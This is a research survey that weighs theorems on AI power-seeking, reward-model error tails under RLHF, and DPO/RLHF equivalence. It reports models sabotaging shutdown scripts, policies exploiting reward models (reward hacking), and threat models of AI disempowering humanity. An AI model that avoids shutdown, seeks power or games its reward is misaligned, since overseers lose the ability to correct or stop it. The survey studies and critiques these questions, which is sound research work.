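- No state from training is reachable from the new situation.

Some of these assumptions matter more than they may appear to. For example, if the agent lost reward at every step it stayed active, shutting down would end the losses.

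The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the hardest to defend. The same reasoning would give a badly wrong answer about image classifiers. The training images are consistent with every labeling of the test images, so if training picked one of those labelings at random, a network with ten categories would get about 10% of the test images right. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels got 85.75% right. Training is much more likely to produce some of the solutions that fit the data than others, and counting the solutions doesn't account for this.

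Krakovna and Kramar's own example also suggests that learned goals are not random. Researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent had learned an unintended goal, as Krakovna and Kramar's argument requires, but it was following a pattern from training. If the rewards for unvisited states were drawn at random, the agent would go somewhere arbitrary.

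A reader might therefore give the bridging premise a credence of 0.05. With $p = 0.6$, the gain from the theorem is $0.05 \times 0.4$, or 0.02. For someone who already accepted Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument, $p$ would be higher and the gain smaller. The weaker claim that training fails to rule out some dangerous goals remains plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one.

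### Turner's change of mind

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the first two papers, came to doubt their relevance. In a September 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he called objective maximization an unnatural frame for the properties people want from advanced AI. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli warned that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

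Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had made a more basic objection in an online exchange with Turner. Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power. It would resemble a cheat sheet listing the right move for every situation, rather than skill. He also argued that people can make useful predictions without knowing the optimal policy. For example, he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it well, would not take over the world.

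Turner replied that physicists start with spherical cows and then add the differences that matter. Economists have defended unrealistic models in the same way. Ngo answered that some simplifications change the phenomenon. If the only way to model the cow as a sphere is to make it infinitely heavy, the model predicts that the cow will swallow the hill. Ngo also pointed out that the goals a network learns could be very different from the reward functions developers write down. Gradient descent may be bad at producing agents that plan toward outcomes at all, in which case the agents could do well in training without developing a drive for power.

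Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had made Turner's work much less impactful. In May 2023, Turner put a similar warning at the top of an early blog post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner still thought the theorems might apply to goals represented inside a network that plans, and considered the retargetability paper an improvement because it moved away from optimal policies.

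No one had found a mistake in the proofs, but Turner had lowered his credence $b$ in the bridging premise. Lowering $b$ removes most of the theorem's support for the conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) argues on other grounds that advanced AI may seek power. It cites the goals that networks might learn in training, and the possibility that training would reinforce a misaligned policy that behaves well only while it expects supervisors to penalize misbehavior. That argument may also be wrong, but it doesn't depend on optimal policies.

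### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the step from these theorems to human extinction or disempowerment. He points out that the argument for catastrophe needs the strong premise that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Showing that power would be useful to them is not enough. Money would be useful to most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

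Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems support a different premise from the claim that an agent would try to take over. They concern avoiding shutdown, which helps explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying. Gaining power in Turner and colleagues' sense also just means getting into a better position to achieve one's goals, so an agent could do it even if its goal were to save the whales.

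This is right about the catastrophic conclusion, and Turner and colleagues presented the resource claim only as a conjecture. But they were also answering the claim that power-seeking requires human-like instincts, and the theorems refute it. A single agent that avoids shutdown purely because of its reward and environment is a counterexample, just as Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier was a counterexample to a general claim about uniform convergence. This use of the theorems doesn't require a premise connecting them to trained networks.

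The second objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and two end states lie outside it, the highest of 100 distinct rewards falls inside Dreamland in 98% of permutations. By the same counting argument, most agents would go there and stay. Either this is true and developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as nearly the same. In the second case, the number of states doesn't predict behavior, and the original argument about shutdown also fails.

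A defender of the theorems can reply that the count should include only differences the agent is likely to care about. An agent with goals about the outside world would treat all of Dreamland as roughly one outcome, but would distinguish many outcomes it could bring about by acting. The agents people worry about may well have such goals, but that is a substantive assumption about their goals, and the theorems were meant to hold without one.

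The last objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its values. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping those two values gives a person who prefers robbery, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options makes most permutations criminal without making Thorstad any more dangerous. Likewise, an agent trained on well-chosen data may be in no danger of acquiring most of the permuted values. Thorstad wrote in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that a theory that ignores designers' choices shows at most that designers should apply some judgment.

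Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards. Their count arguably describes what to expect without information about training, and so shows how much the training has to accomplish. Krakovna and Kramar try to supply that information, but they do so by assuming a random choice among the goals that remain. Thorstad's optimism is not well supported either. As evidence that language models handle badly specified goals sensibly, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused a suggestion to infect all of humanity with tumors to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that the model can recognize the right answer, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do while pursuing a task.

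Tarsney partially defends instrumental convergence in a more general setting without discounted rewards, where an agent has random preferences over final outcomes and maximizes expected utility. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that we can't rank many pairs of options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger if the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. The theory is therefore more informative about a possible future agent than about a chatbot choosing between two replies.

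### Tests of shutdown avoidance

In 2025, the research nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some language models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of math problems. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this much rarer in o3 but did not eliminate it, and some other models complied. These tests established that trained models sometimes avoid shutdown, but not why. *The Veto Variable*, a September 2026 paper on human override, still treats whether frontier models internally represent shutdown as undesirable as an open question.

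The theorems are about the proportion of permuted rewards that favor avoiding shutdown, so a model's sabotage or compliance doesn't test them. A model might disable the shutdown script because training rewarded finishing tasks, or because it misunderstood which instruction took priority. A model that complies might have one of the minority of goals that favor shutdown, or no stable goal at all. A closer test would train many small agents with the same method, permute the rewards over outcomes between runs, and count how many agents avoid shutdown. This would show whether the training method is retargetable. To learn how often ordinary training produces shutdown avoidance, researchers would instead have to vary the rewards and data as developers do.

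## A theorem on reward errors, and the test of its assumption

Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks goals at random is hard to measure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) bases its theorems on the size of a reward model's errors, which is easier to measure. It then tests whether real reward models meet the condition under which the theorems predict trouble.

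Their question is whether the KL penalty in RLHF protects against those errors. Write the reward model's score for a reply as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the reply's true value and $X$ is the error. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. By Kwa and colleagues' account, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found some support for the penalty in 2023, when they saw true performance start to fall once the KL divergence grew too large. Researchers call this decline reward over-optimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

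### Heavy and light tails

The answer depends on how often the starting policy's replies get extreme scores. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, as $1/x^2$ does. A bell curve has a light tail. The paper's first four theorems are, in outline:

1. If a distribution has a heavy tail, some other distribution has a mean as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as anyone likes.
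2. If the tail is light, a small KL divergence allows only a small increase in the mean.
3. The first result carries over to language models. If the starting policy's reward has a heavy tail, some policy earns unlimited average reward at almost no KL cost.
4. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and both have light tails, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's average $V$ without limit.

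Suppose the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a light one. The third theorem implies that some policies get extremely high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. The second implies that their true value is almost the same as the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that optimization achieves nothing, not that the policy does damage. But the second theorem applies only to quantities with light tails. If the harm from rare replies had a heavy tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence could also have much higher expected harm than the starting policy.

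### Large rewards at almost no KL cost

Suppose the chance that a reply's reward exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. A new policy raises that chance to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. Each of these replies earns at least $t$, so the average reward rises by at least about 10, whatever $t$ is. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\left(\ln(10t) - 1\right).$$

For $t = 1{,}000$, the chance rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, with a penalty of 0.082. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, with a penalty of 0.00015. The penalty gets arbitrarily close to zero as the policy shifts toward larger and rarer rewards.

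With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1% also adds about 10 to the average reward, but it requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Choosing a larger $t$ doesn't help, because the starting probability falls too fast.

To apply this to a language model, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of every text with a reward above $t$ by the same factor. A model that writes one token at a time can produce the resulting distribution if it samples each token with the right conditional probability. The theorem assumes that the network can represent those probabilities.

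Independence does the work in the fourth theorem. The optimal policy multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. If $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$, so $V$ improves exactly as if training had used the true value. For example, if $V$ and $X$ are both bell curves with standard deviation 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the average of each rises by 2, so half of the gain in reward is real. (The last step of the paper's printed proof appears to assume its conclusion, but this argument works for tails as thin as a bell curve's.)

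The tails of the error also matter without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for a policy that picks replies above a reward threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separately proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of its error.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one from OpenAssistant with 1.4 billion parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored those with Starling.

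The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts both looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The result for the chatbot's texts matters more, since RLHF doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens. These scores measure $U$, but the theorems' assumptions are about $X$. $U$ could in principle be light-tailed even if the errors were heavy-tailed, because the true value could cancel them out, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

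A bigger problem is that 16,000 samples provide little evidence about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy can produce far rarer ones despite a KL penalty. In the exponential example, a policy needed only 10 nats to give a reply with an original probability of $e^{-1000}$ 1% of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.2377, and Llama's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used it in 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead return only the highest-scoring one in about 630,000 of its ordinary replies.

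The paper gives the resulting gain in average reward as $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329) = 0.0257$, but that subtraction gives 0.0190. The printed answer fits a starting reward of −0.3329, so the paper probably dropped a minus sign. Both gains are very small for 13.35 nats, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion that these reward models look light-tailed. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that a stronger search would find much higher scores.

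Strictly speaking, no real reward model can have a heavy tail, because a model that reads a limited number of tokens has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a maximum score. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The theorem's conclusion then holds only approximately. If the $1/t^2$ tail stops just above 100, a policy can still add about 10 to its average reward by using $t = 100$, but this requires a KL divergence of 0.6 nats, and no larger $t$ is available to reduce it. That could still be a serious problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 blog post about the theorems, the highest rewards found in two reward models were below 100.

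### Errors that depend on true value

Light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are also independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues write that real errors seem to violate this assumption, and one of them called it "required and pretty unrealistic" in a reply under the blog post.

If the errors had light tails and were independent of true value, more optimization would keep helping, but Gao and colleagues saw performance decline. The theorem is useful here because its false conclusion shows that at least one of the assumptions fails for their models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails, since open reward models look light-tailed, though they note that the models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails.

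A counterexample in the paper shows how dependence can defeat light tails. Let $V$ be a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When $V$ is between −1 and 1, the error is a bell curve with standard deviation 2, and otherwise there is no error. A reward of 10 then requires either a true value ten standard deviations above average or an error of about 9, which is only four and a half standard deviations. Nearly all replies with extreme rewards are therefore mediocre ones with large errors. (The paper says that their average true value approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because replies with $V$ near 1 need the smallest errors, but it still never goes higher.)

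Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where true value and error are jointly Gaussian. If their variances are $a$ and $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then replies with rewards above a high threshold $m$ have an average true value of about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

This is positive whenever the true value varies more than the error. But suppose the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value and a correlation of −0.75 with it, so that $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$. The formula then gives $-m/4$, so stricter selection makes the replies worse.

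### Whether training finds these policies

The third theorem is an existence theorem. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, which might allow true value to grow too. A commenter on the blog post objected that a policy can learn to seek rare, enormous rewards only if it encounters some of them in training, where they would stand out as outliers. Kwa and colleagues had written that it could be "impossible" to tell such a policy from the starting one by observing its actions, and they changed this to "difficult" in response.

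Kwa and colleagues later ran an experiment that deliberately satisfied the assumption. They treated one reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the total, with an adaptive KL penalty. At first, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later it repeated the word constantly, and the reward passed one billion.

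So training can find a harmful policy when the errors have a heavy tail, although Kwa and colleagues note that clipping extreme rewards would have prevented this. But this policy was visibly different from the starting model, while those in the proof almost always behave like it and occasionally produce an extreme reply. The experiment therefore supports the claim that heavy-tailed errors are dangerous more strongly than the claim that training exploits them the way the proof describes.

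### Newer reward models

Later measurements have mostly found light upper tails too. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, show two examples, each with 5,000 scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The bulk of the scores was irregularly distributed, but the upper tail closely followed a bell curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 replies to each of four prompts and found that the scores were skewed toward low values. This is weaker evidence because little can be inferred from skewness about the extreme upper end.

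Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also write that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To produce a heavy tail, they raised rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. Under a KL penalty, reply quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. Under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more severely, quality typically rose and leveled off. They also saw heavier tails when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, so light tails on ordinary text may not persist under deliberate attack.

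*Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score, uses only the ranking of the rewards. Raising rewards to a power in this way doesn't change their order, so it has no effect on that method. In RLHF the size of the reward matters, so developers can partly control the tail by rescaling or clipping rewards. Clipping can do harm when extreme rewards reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which under clipping would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

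Light tails don't make best-of-N sampling safe either. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six recent reward models to score 10,000 replies for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both kinds of score follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when N is around

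$$\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations for correct and wrong answers. With a one-point difference in means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, this is about 3,000. The size of the errors here appears to depend on whether the answer is correct, which is the kind of dependence that the fourth theorem excludes.

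### What the theorem is still worth

These measurements lower the credence $b$ that current reward models meet the harmful condition. If $p$ is 0.5 and a reader's $b$ falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the theorem raises their belief that catastrophic Goodhart can occur with these models by 0.025 instead of 0.15.

The theorem still refutes the claim that a KL penalty protects against reward errors whatever their distribution. Developers can also use it to decide what to measure when they adopt a new source of reward. The blog post suggests that heavy tails are more likely in open-ended tasks with real-world outcomes. A developer could track how much of the average reward comes from the top 0.1% of replies, and investigate if that share is large.

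Readers can easily forget that the theorem is conditional. The introduction to the paper on Rényi penalties cites Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed reward-model scores, although they found scores consistent with light tails. The term "heavy tail" can also mislead. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how replies are selected according to the tail of each prompt's scores, but it uses the term to mean that many replies score close to a fixed maximum. Its results therefore don't show whether Kwa and colleagues' condition holds.

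### An assumption further from practice

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) relies on an assumption much less realistic than light tails. In iterative RLHF, developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on the current policy's outputs, so the policy influences its own future rewards. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the gradient of the policy's full objective consists of the usual gradient and a "steering" term for this influence. Standard training ignores the steering term. They argue that the policy then exploits the reward model's blind spots, and that retraining on the results makes them worse.

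The proof assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Retraining then has only one possible result. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so the best parameters are generally not unique.

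Gauthier and colleagues tested a penalty based on the steering term in toy settings and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, where it produced better-aligned replies than standard iterative RLHF. This is direct evidence that the penalty works at this scale, but it doesn't show that the loss is strongly convex, and the penalty uses an approximation to the theorem's term that takes less compute. A closer test of the theory would be to change the policy's outputs slightly, retrain the reward model, and compare the change in its scores with the predicted change. The prediction could be accurate even though the assumption is false, because the formula needs the loss to be strongly convex only near the parameters that retraining reaches.

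## The proof that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback

The theorems about heavy-tailed reward errors apply when developers first train a reward model and then train a policy against it, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of replies that people have compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and proved that it has the same objective as RLHF. They wrote that DPO allows this objective to be "optimized exactly". The algebra is correct, but it relates ideal versions of the two methods. In one later experiment, using DPO to train a model to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate by more than half.

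### Removing the reward model

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ and $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting policy, here called the reference policy. As in the theorems on reward errors, the optimal policy reweights the starting probabilities exponentially:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

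where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof writes the reward in terms of $\pi^*$, which turns the objective into $\beta\ln Z - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. For example, if the reference policy gives two replies equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimum favors the first by a factor of $e^2$, or 88% to 12%.

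For a language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + \beta\ln Z.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The $\ln Z$ terms cancel in the difference. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

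$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l)}\right).$$

In the example, people prefer the first reply 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. Averaged over many such comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy splits its probability 88% to 12% between the two replies, the same split as in RLHF.

### What the equivalence needs

The proof requires preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model also rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

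For each prompt, a chain of comparisons must also connect every possible reply to every other, or the data leave some reward differences undetermined. Real datasets often contain just two replies per prompt.

Finally, training must reach the exact optimum, and the network must be able to represent it. Rafailov and colleagues proved "under mild assumptions" that every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, corresponds to some policy. But that policy can be any probability distribution over replies, and a network with a limited number of parameters can't represent every distribution.

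### How the loss can fall while the preferred answer gets rarer

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.10 each, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. The log-ratio margin rises from 0 to $\ln(0.05/0.001) \approx 3.9$, and with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.52. Meanwhile, about 0.15 of probability moves to answers nobody rated.

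The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's probability had risen to 0.196 and the rejected answer's had fallen to 0.004, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

This is consistent with the theorem. The new policy is the RLHF optimum for a reward function that fits the comparison equally well but gives the unrated answers a higher average reward than the preferred one. Nobody expressed that preference, but the data didn't rule it out.

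A separately trained reward model also has to extrapolate to unrated replies, and it can do so badly. But in RLHF, the policy generates new replies during training and the reward model scores them, so the extrapolation at least affects training directly, whereas standard DPO doesn't sample new replies during training.

### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred replies. They first produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely.

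Their theory explains how this can happen. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each possible next token has its own vector. The token's score is the inner product of the two, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, which is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Then "No" minus "Never" is 0.5, so the embedding moves in the positive direction. A move of 0.5 changes the scores by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

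For longer replies, the theory also involves the hidden embeddings along the way. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected replies. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$H^+\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2.$$

A higher score means that the two replies look more alike to the model, and predicts more displacement.

The proofs use gradient flow, treat the hidden embeddings as parameters that training can adjust freely, and mostly consider a single training example. The CHES score also replaces the theorem's varying coefficients with 1, because the measured coefficients were mostly positive. With so many simplifications, the theory needed a test. Razin and colleagues ranked the comparisons in a large preference dataset by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model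 on each group. In all the models they tried, the preferred replies lost more probability when the group's score was higher. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict these drops in probability. These results are a much better reason to trust the theory than the proofs alone.

The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two small chat models that already refused most unsafe prompts. Each model generated two replies to every prompt, and an automatic judge labeled which replies were refusals. Refusals were preferred to compliance, and a reward model ranked replies of the same type. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so DPO was often lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another.

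| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models had no competing goal of being helpful.

Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Adding ordinary training on the preferred replies also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than the filter did.

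Displacement is often harmless, because the probability may go to replies that are just as good, and DPO has improved many models' general performance. A developer who uses DPO for safety training should still track the probability of the preferred replies and the refusal rate, because the loss can fall whether the displacement is harmless or harmful.

### When the network can't represent the optimum

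Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, constructed a case in which DPO makes a policy worse even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The three possible answers have rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

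Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People usually prefer the first, so DPO increases $\theta$, which also makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ ends up near 0.1 and the average reward falls to about 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would decrease $\theta$ instead. DPO would also decrease $\theta$ if the dataset had equal numbers of comparisons for each of the three pairs, so the outcome depends on which pairs people compared.

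A real network has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible replies. The example doesn't show how often this failure happens in practice.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) shows which of DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback performs better when one of the models is too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization.

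| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both models are adequate. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while the error of a reward model that exploits the sparsity is about $k\ln d/n$. For 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 10,000 comparisons, these are 0.1 and 0.007, ignoring constants. Real rewards may not be sparse in this way, and a reward model has to be trained to exploit sparsity.

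### DPO and RLHF in experiments

In Rafailov and colleagues' own tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better. The RLHF runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. In writing positive movie reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This result supports DPO as a practical method, but it is also evidence that real training runs don't reach the theorem's optimum, because the two methods would have tied if both had reached it.

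Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* In a safety test with Llama 2 7B, PPO raised the share of safe replies from 41.6% to 99.5%, while DPO raised it only to 55.4%. DPO reached 71.8% when they first trained the model on safe replies from the preference dataset, and 99.9% when they repeatedly collected new replies from the current model and labeled them with a reward model, although the resulting model's replies were less helpful than those of the PPO model. Both changes narrowed the gap between the preference data and the model's own replies, which supports the view that poor coverage was a large part of the problem. On a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% after PPO training and none after DPO training.

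PPO's success depended on careful tuning. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, basic PPO reduced the pass rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while tuned PPO raised it to 44.4%. One of the improvements was to update the reference policy slowly during training, which changes the objective. So Xu and colleagues compared two practical training procedures, and their best PPO runs optimized a different objective from the one in Rafailov and colleagues' proof.

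In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison using Qwen 2.5 models. At 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning scored 58.0% on grade-school math problems and DPO scored 49.1%. On harder competition problems, the five methods tested scored within 0.54 percentage points of each other. Agreement on one benchmark is weak evidence that two methods produce the same model. The reinforcement learning runs also had no KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't directly test the equivalence.

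Li also compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss, many of which had their own theoretical arguments. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. With five runs each at a single model size, the study could have missed an improvement of a few points.

Developers can use both methods. According to *WildTrace* (2026), the open Olmo 3 models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

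### Guarantees as advertising

Later papers modeled their theoretical claims on DPO's proof, and some of these claims sound stronger than they are. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the equivalence fails whenever the RLHF optimum ranks a rejected reply above the preferred one. This can happen if the reference policy strongly favors the rejected reply. Suppose it gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.5. If the preferred reply's reward is 0.2 higher and $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF optimum still makes the rejected reply nearly seven times as likely as the preferred one.

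But the derivation of DPO does not use that ranking. With Bradley–Terry data, the DPO loss is lowest at the same seven-to-one ratio, so the two methods still agree in favoring the wrong reply. The example is a fair criticism of the objective they share but not a counterexample to their equivalence.

Yang and colleagues propose a modified loss and claim "provable alignment" in their subtitle. Their central guarantee is that the optimal policy gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair in the training data. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001 meets this guarantee, even if the preferred reply started at 0.10 and the lost probability went to harmful answers. They also rate most of their assumptions as "mild" in a table.

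*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) includes a table comparing methods for making a model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness, or cost, below a limit. The table lists the paper's own method, PD-DPO, as having "theoretical guarantees on the output policy" and Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains separate reward and cost models, as lacking them.

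The "Yes" applies to a different algorithm from the one Du, Kong and Srikant ran. The proof restricts which policies training may consider at each step, and they state openly that their implementation drops those restrictions. The theorem also assumes that each reply to each prompt has its own adjustable probability, and they leave policies with shared parameters, such as neural networks, to future work.

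Even for the algorithm in the proof, the bound is vacuous for a language model. It contains a term for how well the preference data cover the policy's replies. Nearly everything a language model writes is absent from those data, and for such replies the term is at least as large as the highest possible value of the quantity being bounded.

A table like this can also make a more realistic theorem look worse. This one lists four assumptions for CAID, a rival method, and two for PD-DPO. One of CAID's extra assumptions limits the error from using a parameterized policy. PD-DPO's proof doesn't need this assumption because it doesn't cover such policies.

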